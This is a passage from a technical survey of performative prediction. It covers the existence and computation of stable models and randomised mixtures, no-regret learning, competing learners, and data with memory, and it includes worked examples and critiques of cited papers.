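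Computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in a version of the classification problem with endogenous costs, where the decision-maker's choice of classifier also determines what each change to a record costs, for example through audits and penalties. The decision-maker and the applicants each choose from a finite list and may randomise. The proof starts from a two-player game in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Each column of the game becomes a classifier, and each row becomes a single record that all applicants adopt. The classifiers' outputs reproduce one player's payoffs, and the costs reproduce the other's, multiplied by a number so large that acceptance hardly matters to the applicants. An equilibrium of the classification problem is then almost an equilibrium of the original game. The proof needs costs that can vary freely between classifiers, so it doesn't apply to a lender whose applicants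 face the same costs whatever model it uses.

Optimal classifiers, like stable ones, are hard to find. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues showed that finding the classifier that is most accurate after applicants respond is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues add that even finding a local optimum, which changing any single record's label wouldn't improve, is at least as hard as any problem in PLS. Problems in this class can be solved by repeated local improvements, but the number of steps may be exponential. Their proof encodes the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that moving any single node wouldn't increase the total weight of the links between the groups.

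## Does an equilibrium always exist if the developer may randomise over models?

If a small change in the model can make the data jump, there may be no stable model, and when feedback is strong, a stable model may exist but be too hard to find. For convex losses, a developer can avoid both problems, at least approximately, by choosing the deployed model at random and requiring equilibrium only on average. Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo worked this out in two papers. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows that many standard learning algorithms produce a suitable distribution over models, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* shows how to find one with far fewer deployments.

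### Equilibrium on average

Let μ be a probability distribution over the models in Θ. The developer draws a model θ from μ and deploys it, the data come from D(θ), and the developer pools the data from all the draws. The gap of the mixture is

gap(μ) = E[R(θ, θ)] − min E[R(θ′, θ)],

where E averages over the draws of θ, and the minimum is over all fixed models θ′. The gap is therefore the loss that the developer incurs minus the loss of the best single model on the pooled data. A mixture is ε-stable if its gap is at most ε, and exactly stable if its gap is at most 0. (The gap can be negative, because several models may each fit their own data better than any one model fits all the data together.) If μ always draws the same model, this is the earlier definition of a stable model.

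In the game between a learner and a population, a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium and a stable mixture to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which Moulin and Vial introduced in 1978. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint choice for all the players, each player decides before the draw whether to follow it or commit to one fixed action, and nobody gains by committing. For a stable mixture, the mediator draws θ, the learner deploys it and the population reacts to it. The population gains nothing by committing because its behaviour already matches the model, and the learner can't lower its average loss by committing to a single model.

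Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium (1974) is stricter, because players see their own part of the draw before deciding whether to follow it. A developer who sees θ also knows that the data will come from D(θ), so this version would require almost every drawn model to be stable on its own, and randomising would not help. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. If the player may revise the draw in any way, some point in the mixture must approximately solve the original problem, so finding a solution is PPAD-hard again. If the player may revise it only by a linear rule, a solution can still be found in polynomial time.

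### Why no-regret algorithms are enough

Suppose that in each round t the developer deploys θₜ, observes one data point zₜ from D(θₜ), and updates the model. After T rounds, the regret is

Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ),

where the minimum is over fixed models θ, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm makes Regret/T shrink to zero for every sequence of data, even if an opponent picks each zₜ after seeing θₜ.

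This sounds like too much to ask, but for convex losses gradient descent achieves it. Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss at θₜ on the data point zₜ, and let the next model be the point of Θ nearest to θₜ − ηgₜ. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to a model θ* in that set, so

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2ηgₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

When we add these inequalities over all rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and the last. If no gradient is longer than M and no two models are more than Δ apart, this leaves

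Σ gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) ≤ Δ²/(2η) + ηTM²/2,

which equals MΔ√T for the step size η = Δ/(M√T). By convexity, the sum on the left is at least the amount by which the developer's total loss exceeds that of θ*. So Regret/T is at most MΔ/√T. The only thing this calculation uses about the data is the bound M.

The main theorem of *The Stability of Online Algorithms* says that the uniform mixture over the models θ₁, …, θ_T of any deterministic no-regret algorithm is (Regret/T)-stable. The loss must be bounded, but the distribution map can be anything. For the proof, fix a competitor θ* and compare two quantities in each round:

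- the expected excess loss, eₜ = R(θₜ, θₜ) − R(θ*, θₜ);
- the observed excess loss, xₜ = ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ*).

The mixture's disadvantage against θ* is the average of the eₜ, which splits into two parts:

average of eₜ = average of (eₜ − xₜ) + average of xₜ.

The average of the xₜ is at most Regret/T. The differences eₜ − xₜ form a martingale difference sequence, because once the past has fixed θₜ, the data point zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so each difference has mean zero. Their average over all rounds therefore has expectation zero, which completes the proof. The proof does not require continuity, because it never compares D(θ) with D(θ′). Almost the same proof covers several learners and data that depend on earlier models.

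The theorem's guarantee holds only in expectation. If the developer repeated the whole process many times, no competitor fixed in advance would do better on average by more than Regret/T. In a single run, the best competitor can exceed this bound by fitting chance features of that run's sample. Farina and Perdomo prove a high-probability bound for a single run, with an extra term that shrinks roughly like √(d/T), where d is the number of parameters. They leave open whether a faster rate is possible. The extra term disappears if the developer collects so much data in each round that it effectively sees all of D(θₜ).

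### How fast the gap shrinks

Known regret bounds now translate directly into bounds on the gap, averaged over runs as above.

| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on the gap after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent with steps Δ/(M√t) | 1.5MΔ/√T |
| γ-strongly convex | Gradient descent with steps 1/(γt), or a full refit to all the data so far | M²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) |
| Squared loss or log loss in regression | Online Newton step | 2(1/α + MΔ)·d·ln T/T |

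With M = Δ = γ = 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 22,500 rounds for a convex loss and about 340 for a strongly convex one.

The last row is included because the usual regression losses aren't strongly convex on a single case. A change in the weights that leaves one person's prediction the same also leaves the loss on that person unchanged. But these losses curve in the direction of their own gradient, a property called exp-concavity, and α measures how much. The online Newton step uses this curvature to choose its steps. For the squared loss (y − θ·x)², α is ½ if errors never exceed 1. For log loss, α can be tiny. If a model can be wrong while its log-odds are as high as 5 (a probability of 99.3%), α is e⁻⁵ and 1/α is about 148, so the fast rate may take a very long time to help.

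### The cutoff example with two models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms* gives a version of the cutoff example in which everyone falls ill (y = 1) if the forecast is ½ or less and stays well (y = 0) if it is higher.

Suppose the developer deploys ½ half of the time and ½ + δ the other half. The forecast ½ meets the outcome 1 and has a loss of ¼. The forecast ½ + δ meets the outcome 0 and has a loss of (½ + δ)² = ¼ + δ + δ². In the pooled data, half of the outcomes are 1, so the best fixed forecast is ½, with a loss of ¼. The gap is therefore

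(δ + δ²)/2,

or about 0.005 for δ = 0.01. (In the original version from Perdomo and colleagues, where a forecast of exactly ½ leads to treatment, ½ and ½ − δ give the same gap.)

Refitting to all the data so far finds such a mixture without any information about the cutoff. If the first forecast is ½, the later ones are 1, ½, 0.667, ½, 0.6, ½ and so on. The uniform mixture over these forecasts has a gap of 0.119 after 10 rounds, 0.018 after 100 and 0.0024 after 1,000. Retraining on only the latest data alternates between 0 and 1, and an equal mixture of those two forecasts has a gap of ¾. Farina and Perdomo describe retraining as a no-regret algorithm, but their result covers only retraining on all the data so far.

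The gap can be arbitrarily small but never zero. Let p be the probability that the mixture draws a forecast of ½ or less, so that a share p of the pooled outcomes are 1. The best fixed forecast is then p, and its loss is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼ and equals ¼ only when p = ½. A forecast θ of ½ or less has a loss of (1 − θ)² on its own data, and a higher one has a loss of θ². Both are at least ¼, with equality only at θ = ½. A zero gap would therefore require the mixture's own loss to be ¼, so the mixture would have to draw ½ every time. But then p = 1 and the best fixed forecast has zero loss, so the gap is ¼.

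Whether an equilibrium always exists depends on whether a mixture with a small gap counts as one. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* states a theorem that, for any positive number, some mixture has a gap smaller than that number, but it also gives an example in which no mixture has a gap of zero. The conclusion in its introduction that a stable mixture "must therefore exist" is too strong if stability requires a gap of exactly zero.

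As refitting continues, its forecasts get closer to ½. *The Stability of Online Algorithms* points out that the limiting distribution is performatively optimal, but that distribution is not stable. It always draws ½, which has a gap of ¼, even though the mixtures that approach it have gaps that approach zero.

### Existence from the minimax theorem

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* also proves existence without any learning algorithm. Imagine that one player chooses a mixture μ, a critic chooses a competitor θ′, and the critic's payoff is

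Φ(μ, θ′) = E[R(θ, θ) − R(θ′, θ)].

If the critic had to choose first, the other player could deploy θ′ every time, and the payoff would be zero. In a stable mixture the order is reversed, because the critic looks for the best competitor after the mixture is fixed. By Maurice Sion's minimax theorem (1958), the order doesn't affect the value of the game if the payoff is linear in μ and concave and continuous in θ′, and Θ is convex and compact. The payoff is always linear in μ, because it is an average over draws, and it is concave in θ′ if the loss is convex. So for any positive number, some mixture keeps the critic's best payoff below it.

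The distribution map enters only through averages over the mixture μ, so jumps in the map can rule out an exact equilibrium but not an approximate one. With jumps, the gap can change abruptly as the mixture changes and may not attain its infimum. If the data are bounded and vary continuously, Kakutani's theorem already gives an exactly stable model for a continuous convex loss. For such losses, mixtures help with existence only where the data jump, and elsewhere their advantage is that they are easier to find.

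The two existence proofs are closely related because the minimax theorem for finite games follows from the existence of no-regret algorithms (*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2019).

### Randomising does not replace convexity

Randomising over a shortlist of models does not always produce an equilibrium. When the navigation service could announce only "clear" or "jam", either announcement was wrong 80% of the time, so any mixture of the two is also wrong 80% of the time. On the pooled data from any such mixture, one of the two fixed announcements is wrong at most 50% of the time, which leaves a gap of at least 0.3. Nash's theorem for finite games does not apply here because it assumes that players respond to each other's probabilities, whereas these drivers hear the announcement before they choose a road.

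The loss must also be convex. In the waste-plant example, the homes follow the plant with strength c. For c up to 1, the best mixture puts the plant at each end half the time and has a gap of c, so it is nearly stable only when the feedback is weak. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* has a similar example in which every mixture has a gap of at least ¼. Because they require convexity, these theorems don't cover the weights of a neural network, but they do cover a developer who retrains only a final linear layer with a convex loss.

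### A stricter kind of stable mixture

The definition of a stable mixture accepts some strange equilibria. In an example from the same paper, forecasts lie between 0 and 1, the loss is ½(z − θ)², and the outcome is always ⅔ of the forecast. Feedback is weak (ρ = ⅔), and 0 is the only stable single forecast. But a mixture that draws 0 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ¾ is also exactly stable, even though the forecast it usually deploys is ⅓ above the outcome. The mixture's average loss is 1/24, and the best fixed forecast for its pooled outcomes of 0 and ⅔ is ½, which has the same average loss.

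Worse, the forecasts behind a nearly stable mixture can keep rising. Let forecasts range from 0 to 100, let the loss be (z − θ)², and let the outcome be one unit above the forecast, as in the watch-time example. A developer who starts at 0 and refits to all the data so far gets 1, 1.5, 1.83 and so on. Every forecast is one unit too low. But the outcomes spread out as they rise, so a fixed forecast does badly too, and the uniform mixture over T rounds has a gap of

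(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/T)/T.

After 1,000 rounds this is 0.0075, while the forecast has reached about 7.5 and is still rising. It would take about 10⁴³ rounds to reach the cap of 100. *The Stability of Online Algorithms* suggests that its theorem explains why common algorithms "prevent runaway feedback loops", but a small gap doesn't rule out a slow runaway like this one.

A condition on gradients excludes both examples. With V(θ) = ∇R(θ, θ) as before, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* calls a mixture EVI-stable to within ε if

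E[V(θ)·(θ − θ′)] ≤ ε for every θ′ in Θ.

This is first-order stability averaged over the draws. EVI stands for expected variational inequality, Zhang and colleagues' name for conditions of this form. In games, such conditions lead to a notion slightly weaker than coarse correlated equilibrium, because it limits only the players' total gain from committing. According to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025), EVIs relate to this weaker notion as ordinary variational inequalities relate to Nash equilibria.

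With a convex loss, V(θ)·(θ − θ′) is at least R(θ, θ) − R(θ′, θ), so an EVI-stable mixture is also stable to within ε. The converse fails. In the example with outcomes at ⅔ of the forecast, the left-hand side reaches ¼. In the watch-time example, the gradient is always −2, and the left-hand side reaches about 187 after 1,000 rounds. Gradient descent would do better there, because the proof of its regret bound limits this sum of inner products. With the step sizes in the table, gradient descent raises the forecast to the cap in about 2,500 rounds.

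Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under this stricter notion, and their proof shows how little randomness it needs. They replace V(θ) with its average over the models within a small distance δ of θ. The averaged gradient is continuous even if V jumps, so by Brouwer's theorem there is a model at which it points in no improving direction. The uniform mixture over that model's δ-neighbourhood is then EVI-stable to within Mδ. In the cutoff example, this means drawing the forecast uniformly from 0.49 to 0.51. However, because the proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, it doesn't show where to centre the mixture.

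### Finding a mixture in few deployments

Deploying thousands of models is rarely practical. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their algorithm uses more data so that it needs fewer deployments.

The algorithm keeps a region of possible competitors, which at first is all of Θ. In each round the developer deploys a model θₜ near the centre of the region and uses a large sample to estimate V(θₜ). By convexity, any θ′ with V(θₜ)·(θ′ − θₜ) > 0 has a higher loss than θₜ on the data from θₜ, so the developer removes those models. The remaining models might still beat every model deployed so far. If a competitor beat all the deployed models by a clear margin, so would a small ball of models near it. Once the region is too small to contain such a ball, there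 is no such competitor. The minimax theorem then guarantees that the developer can weight the deployed models so that no competitor beats them by more than ε on average, and the developer can compute these weights without deploying anything else.

In the cutoff example, the developer first deploys ½. Everyone falls ill and the slope of the loss is −1, so the developer removes all forecasts below ½. The developer then deploys ¾, which keeps everyone well, and removes all forecasts above ¾. The next deployments are 5/8, 9/16 and so on. After seven deployments, the remaining interval runs from ½ to ½ + 1/128, and putting equal weights on its two ends gives a gap of 0.004. Refitting to all the data so far takes about 560 rounds to reach a gap that small.

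With d parameters, the algorithm needs about d·log(1/ε) deployments, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the distribution map. For 10 parameters and ε = 0.01, this is about 46 deployments, ignoring constants, compared with 22,500 rounds of gradient descent. At two years per round, even 46 deployments would take a lender 92 years. Each deployment needs a sample of order 1/ε² for a convex loss, or 1/ε for a strongly convex one. With the smaller sample, the mixture is ε-stable but EVI-stable only to within about √ε. It isn't known whether any method could use less data in total.

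No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Farina and Perdomo prove that if ε is at most of order 1/d, every method needs on the order of d·log(1/ε) deployments, or 1/ε² if that is smaller. In their proof, the population's response encodes the problem of minimising an unknown convex function f. Deploying θ reveals the value and slope of f at θ, and the average of the models in any ε-stable mixture minimises f to within ε. Known limits on how quickly such functions can be minimised therefore also apply to finding stable mixtures.

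### Turning a mixture into one model

When feedback is weak enough, the developer can deploy a single model instead of randomising. Suppose the loss and the distribution map meet the conditions of the convergence theorem, except that ρ may equal 1. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* shows that if a mixture is EVI-stable to within ε, its mean model θ̄ is ε-stable.

To see why, let φ be the best refit to the data from θ̄. EVI-stability says that, on average, the models in the mixture have little to gain by moving towards φ on their own data. To reach a statement about the data from θ̄, we have to replace D(θ) by D(θ̄), which changes the gradient by at most Lβ‖θ − θ̄‖. Strong convexity pays for this change. The result is

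R(θ̄, θ̄) − R(φ, θ̄) ≤ ε + ½(Lβ − γ)·(E‖θ − φ‖² + E‖θ − θ̄‖²),

and the last term is zero or negative when Lβ ≤ γ, that is, when ρ ≤ 1.

For example, when the outcome was 1 − θ (ρ = 1), plain retraining alternated between θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.4. For the loss ½(z − θ)², an equal mixture of these two models is EVI-stable to within 0.02, and the single model at their mean, θ = ½, is exactly stable.

If either condition fails, the mean of a mixture may not be stable. When the outcome is ⅔ of the forecast, ρ is only ⅔, and the mixture of 0 and 1 with mean 0.75 is stable but not EVI-stable. Its mean isn't stable, because a forecast of 0.75 produces an outcome of 0.5. If the outcome is instead ½ + 1.5(θ − ½), then 0 and 1 are both stable, so every mixture of them is exactly EVI-stable. But the mixture with weights of ¼ and ¾ again has mean 0.75, which retraining moves to 0.875.

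The number of deployments needed for a given loss gap does not grow as ρ approaches 1, unlike the number of rounds of plain retraining. Getting close to the stable model itself is harder. The squared distance from θ̄ to it is at most

2ε/((γ − Lβ)(1 − ρ)²).

With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this guarantees a distance of 0.1 only if ε is 0.000005 or less.

### Can a developer justify the lottery?

When ρ is above 1, the developer may have to keep randomising over models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms* defends this with the example of Wisconsin's dropout predictions. Students respond to the prediction they receive, not to the randomisation behind it. If the mixture of models is stable, no single model would have done better on average across all the students, so the education department has no reason to retrain.

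That holds if the department looks only at the pooled data. But it presumably knows which model it used for each student, and checking each model separately would reveal the errors, as it would in the earlier lottery between forecasts of 49% and 51%. In the cutoff example, refitting to the data from either forecast alone would appear to remove the whole loss of about 0.25, while the mixture's gap is only 0.005. The developer therefore has a reason to stop retraining at a mixture only if it has already decided to judge its models together.

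The defence also assumes that people react after the draw. If applicants take a year to improve their records while a bank draws a new model every month, they can only react to the lottery as a whole. All the models are then judged on the same data, and the mixture is ε-stable only if its models are, on average, within ε of the best fit to those data. The theorems don't guarantee that such a mixture exists, because D(θ) no longer describes the data that result when the bank uses θ.

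Randomising also raises a question of fairness, since a lottery can treat two identical people differently. This is easier to defend when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. If a school has tutors for only half of the students at risk, for example, it could also use the random assignment to learn whether tutoring works. A lottery is much harder to defend in the cutoff example, where the treatment always works and its supply is not limited. Predicting 0.51 for every patient would get everyone treated, with a predictive loss of 0.260. The nearly stable mixture lowers that loss to 0.255, but half of the patients fall ill.

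## What changes when several learners share the data, or the data remember earlier models?

Several mapping apps may forecast travel times on the same roads, and drivers pick their routes after seeing the forecasts. Travel times then depend on every app's model, so a developer who retrains is partly reacting to its competitors. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to this case. Learner i deploys a model θᵢ from its own set Θᵢ, and its data come from a distribution Dᵢ(θ) that depends on the whole profile θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ). A profile is stable if each learner's model θᵢ is a best fit to data from Dᵢ(θ).

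Kakutani's theorem still guarantees a stable profile if every Θᵢ is convex and compact, the data are bounded and vary continuously with the profile, and each loss is continuous and convex in the learner's own model. Let Gᵢ(θ) be the set of learner i's best refits to Dᵢ(θ), and let G(θ) be the set of profiles that take one model from each Gᵢ(θ). The set of all profiles is convex and compact because every Θᵢ is. Each Gᵢ has non-empty, convex values and a closed graph, by the same proof as for one learner, and G inherits these properties. No learner's loss has to be convex in the other learners' models, because each learner refits only its own. This again holds however strong the feedback is.

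### Learners who foresee their effect on the data

A stable profile is what learners reach if they retrain without asking how their own models change the data. In a Nash equilibrium of the game among learners, each one does take this effect into account, while treating the other learners' models as fixed. (The earlier game, whose Nash equilibria were the stable models, was between one learner and the population.)

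The difference shows up if two forecasters share the coin from the first example and each has half of the original influence:

P(heads | X) = ½ + 0.2X + 0.1(θ₁ + θ₂)X.

Forecaster i predicts heads with probability ½ + θᵢX, and its expected squared error works out as

¼ − 2θᵢB + θᵢ², where B = 0.2 + 0.1(θ₁ + θ₂).

A forecaster that retrains treats B as fixed and sets θᵢ = B. If it instead accounts for B rising with θᵢ, its best choice satisfies 0.9θᵢ = B.

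| Solution | θ for each forecaster | Loss for each forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Stable profile | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.286 | 0.1847 |
| Lowest total loss | 0.333 | 0.1833 |

The first and last rows match the stable model and the optimum for a single forecaster with all the influence. The Nash equilibrium falls between them because each forecaster counts its own benefit from a more lopsided coin but not its competitor's. With ten forecasters sharing the same total influence, the Nash equilibrium drops to 0.256. A forecaster with a tiny share of the influence has almost no effect on the data to anticipate, so in a crowded market of this kind the Nash equilibrium nearly coincides with the stable model.

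Nash equilibria are harder to prove to exist and harder for learners to reach. A convex loss doesn't guarantee that a learner's risk is convex in its own model when the data depend on that model, so Kakutani's theorem may not apply. The learners also have to estimate how their models affect the data. Narang and colleagues find that methods using only observed losses need on the order of d²/ε² samples, even in games with a strong form of convexity. If the data depend linearly on the models and each learner knows its own effect, the number falls to the order of d/ε. For 10 parameters and ε = 0.01, this reduces the number of samples from a million to a thousand, ignoring constants.

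### A constraint that the learners share

*Decentralized Noncooperative Games with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Yan and Cao, NeurIPS 2024) bounds the distance between a stable profile and a Nash equilibrium. The bound grows with each learner's influence on its own data and is zero if no learner has such influence, as the coin example suggests. In simulations of competing producers and of a ride-share market, the gap widened as feedback grew but stayed small.

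Their learners also share a constraint, such as the capacity of a road. They claim that their conditions guarantee exactly one stable profile and exactly one Nash equilibrium, but this is wrong for equilibria as they define them. Suppose two delivery firms each want to send one unit of traffic along a road that can carry only one unit. Firm i's loss is ½(xᵢ − 1)², with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and the data don't respond to the firms. If the second firm sends x₂, the first does best by filling the remaining space. So every split of the full capacity is an equilibrium, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). These two are 1.41 apart, although the distance bound is zero here.

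The variational equilibrium, in which an extra unit of capacity is worth the same to both firms, is unique, and here it is the even split. A variational equilibrium also exists under strong feedback if the gradients are continuous and the set of profiles that meet the shared constraint is non-empty, convex and compact. The proof applies Brouwer's theorem to a joint gradient step followed by a projection onto that set. But if the firms refit separately, they may reach a different equilibrium from the even split.

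### When does joint retraining converge?

Let ρᵢ = Lᵢβᵢ/γᵢ be learner i's own feedback strength, where Lᵢ measures how far its data move per unit of change in the whole profile. Narang and colleagues showed that the stable profile is unique and that joint retraining converges to it if

√(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²) < 1.

When the profile moves a distance 1, learner i's refit moves at most ρᵢ. The squared distance between two profiles is the sum of the squared distances between their models, so the refitted profile moves at most √(Σρᵢ²). If every ρᵢ is 0.4, this bound is 0.8 for four learners, which meets the condition, and 1.2 for nine, which fails it even though each of the nine would comfortably pass the test for a single learner.

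This condition can be exact when all the learners forecast the same outcome. If the outcome is s + b(f₁ + … + fₙ), each learner has ρᵢ = |b|√n. With nine learners, ρᵢ = 0.4 and positive b, b is 0.133. When all nine raise their forecasts by one unit, the outcome rises by 1.2 units, so an error they share grows by 20% a round. Yan and Cao say their own condition scales well with the number of learners, but this is because they hold the total influence on each learner's data fixed, so each learner's influence shrinks as more join.

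The condition is too strict when each learner's data depend on only a few other models. Suppose the nine learners form a ring, and each one's data respond only to the next learner's model, with strength 0.4. After each refit, a learner's error is 0.4 times its neighbour's previous error, so the errors shrink to 40% of their size each round even though the formula still gives 1.2.

*The Reflexivity Threshold*, a preprint from October 2026, replaces the formula with one that accounts for who affects whom. The entry Γᵢⱼ of its matrix Γ bounds how far learner i's refit moves per unit of change in learner j's model. Retraining converges if the spectral radius of Γ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. For the ring it is 0.4. The proof of this half is sound. If the vector e lists the distance between two profiles for each learner, then after one round of retraining the distances are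 at most Γe. Repeated multiplication by Γ shrinks any vector to zero when the spectral radius is below 1.

The profiles may move away from the equilibrium before converging to it, as they did in a simulation of 100 learners with a spectral radius of 0.5. A spectral radius above 1 doesn't prove that retraining fails, because Γ doesn't capture whether effects reinforce or oppose each other.

The preprint also claims a converse: when the spectral radius is above 1, there are problems on which every learning rule does badly for a while. In its example, average outcomes lean in one of two opposite directions, and noise hides which. The learners need about 1/x rounds to tell, where x is the spectral radius minus 1, and they lose a fixed amount in each round until then.

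The argument proves that statement, but it doesn't show that a spectral radius of 1 is a threshold. The delay comes entirely from the noise, whose variance the construction sets in proportion to 1/x. With the same noise, every step also holds if the spectral radius is 0.5, or even 0, when the models have no effect on the data. The convergence half, by contrast, assumes that learners see exact averages, without noise.

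Plain retraining does have a threshold. If outcomes are an affine function of the forecasts with non-negative feedback matrix Γ, and the forecasts are unbounded, then by a standard result in linear algebra, retraining converges to the same profile from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of Γ is below 1. A more sophisticated rule may still converge above this threshold. The preprint includes the NeurIPS submission checklist but doesn't mention an acceptance.

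### Chaos around a unique equilibrium

Small steps can also fail when enough learners take them at once. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study learners who all predict the same outcome, such as a future price, with a weighted average of several features. Each learner's forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, in proportion to the learner's influence λᵢ. If no feature is redundant, exactly one stable profile exists, however large the total influence, and in this model it also has the lowest total loss.

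The learners update their weights by exponentiated gradient descent rather than refitting completely. Each update multiplies every weight by an exponential factor, which is smaller the more steeply the loss rises with that weight, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The updates converge if the learning rate is low enough for the learners' influences on the data. But whatever the learning rate, enough total influence produces chaos in some problems with only two features.

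A single learner with enough influence is sufficient to cause chaos in the formal sense of Li and Yorke. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again.

A simple case shows how the number of learners matters. Take two uncorrelated, equally informative features with variance 1, identical learners with λ = 1, and a learning rate of 0.1. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the learners' common error by about

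1 − 0.1(1 + n).

With 18 learners, the error is multiplied by −0.9 each round, so it changes sign each time and slowly dies out. With 20, the factor is −1.1, and the error grows. This is only the loss of stability, which comes before any chaos. A learning rate that a developer has tested and found safe can therefore become unsafe when competitors enter the market, even if the developer changes nothing.

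### Data with a memory

Borrowers don't all react to a new credit model at once. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the deployed model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

Here dₜ, the distribution of the data in round t, is the population's state, and Tr is a fixed transition rule. An equilibrium is now a pair (d, θ) such that the population stays at d while θ is in use, and θ is a best fit to d.

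An equilibrium pair of a data state and a model exists, however strong the feedback, if the data are bounded, Tr is continuous, Θ is convex and compact, and the loss is continuous and convex in the model. This follows from the Fan–Glicksberg fixed-point theorem. The population may not converge to this equilibrium, even if the developer never changes the model. For example, if each round's average outcome is 1 minus the previous round's, the equilibrium average is ½, but an average that starts at 0.8 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2.

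In one of their examples, a share α of the population responds to the new model each round and the rest carry on as before:

dₜ = (1 − α)dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ).

In equilibrium, dₜ = dₜ₋₁ = d, which implies d = D(θ). The model is then a best fit to D(θ), so the equilibria are exactly the stable models of the theory without memory, and slow reactions affect only the path the data and model take over time.

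Take the single-forecaster coin with μ = a = 0.2 and let half of the population respond each round. Starting from data produced by θ = 0, the refits are 0.2, 0.22, 0.232 and 0.239. They still approach 0.25, but more slowly than when everyone responds at once. In general, if ρ is below 1, each round multiplies the bound on the distance to equilibrium by

1 − α(1 − ρ).

In each round, the share α of the data that responds to the new model ends up at most ρ times as far from equilibrium, while the rest stays as far away as before. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, cutting the distance to a thousandth takes up to 83 rounds, compared with up to 5 when all the data respond.

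When feedback is self-defeating, memory in the data can help retraining converge. Retraining ended in a cycle when the outcome was ½ − 1.5(θ − ½), but if only half of the population responds each round, the forecasts converge to ½, exactly as they did with damped retraining.

Memory also weakens the check for stability. At θ = 0.2, the coin's long-run bias is 0.24, so the model's forecast for X = +1 is 0.04 too low. If a tenth of the population has responded, the measured error is only 0.004. A developer could easily mistake this for sampling noise and stop retraining.

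Brown and colleagues prove convergence for transition rules in general. Let J be a number such that one round's data change by at most J times the combined change in the previous data and the model. Their condition is

J(1 + β/γ) < 1,

which looks stricter than the usual one. But if the developer keeps a model in use until the data settle, the sensitivity of the settled data to the model is at most J/(1 − J), and the condition says precisely that this long-run sensitivity times β/γ is below 1. In their example of failure, the outcome is 1 plus J times the sum of the last outcome and the forecast. With J = 0.6, the settled outcome rises by 1.5 for each unit of forecast, and retraining diverges.

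The theorem is of little use for slow populations because J must account for both memory and response. Under the share rule, J is at least 1 − α, so the theorem needs α above ½, whereas the direct calculation works for any α.

The developer could instead wait for the data to settle before each refit, which saves refits but usually takes longer overall. Brown and colleagues compared the two schedules on three groups of simulated loan applicants. One group responded to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Over the first ten rounds of ordinary retraining, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest. Waiting for the data to settle reduced this gap only to 2.09%. All groups did equally well once the predictions had settled, so looking only at the equilibrium would have missed the slowest group's earlier disadvantage.

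Other kinds of memory can add equilibria. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the population is a mix of fixed groups whose shares change according to how accurate the model is for each. For example, suppose group A's outcome is always 1, group B's is always 0, and the developer must give everyone the same forecast. With squared error, the best forecast equals A's share of the population, so it is more accurate for the larger group. If the better-served group grows at the other's expense, a slight majority eventually becomes the whole population. A population of only A, a population of only B, and an even split are then all equilibria, but any small disturbance destroys the even split.

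Optimality also becomes harder to define, because a model's loss now depends on the state of the data when the developer deploys it. Brown and colleagues compare models by their loss after the data settle, which covers only developers who never change their model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the full problem is a Markov decision process, in which the data distribution is the state and deploying a model is an action, so the best strategy may be a planned sequence of models.

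### Data that are only partly performative

Some data change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, such as a recession. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both kinds of change:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − ωₜ)D(θ) + ωₜPₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that the developer can't influence and ωₜ is its share of the data. (They write αₜ for this share, but it plays a different role from the α above.) People who haven't yet responded to a model eventually do, whereas the outside share never does, so it changes the equilibrium itself. If half of the tosses come from a coin that ignores the forecasts and keeps its bias of 0.2, the stable model is 0.222 instead of 0.25.

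Each round now has its own stable model, and each refit multiplies the current model's distance from it by at most (1 − ωₜ)ρ. Outside data can therefore stabilise retraining. If ρ = 1.5, drawing 40% of the data from outside (ωₜ = 0.4) reduces this factor from 1.5 to 0.9.

But if Pₜ drifts, the target moves. Suppose the stable model shifts by 0.01 per round. With a factor of 0.9, the deployed model may end up trailing it by as much as 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, ten times the drift. The main theorem of Lee and Zrnic bounds the total excess loss, relative to the stable model of each round, by a multiple of the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable models travel. A steady outside share thus helps a developer more than a volatile one. (The same question arises for generative models trained on a blend of human-made and generated data.)

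### What no-regret learning still guarantees

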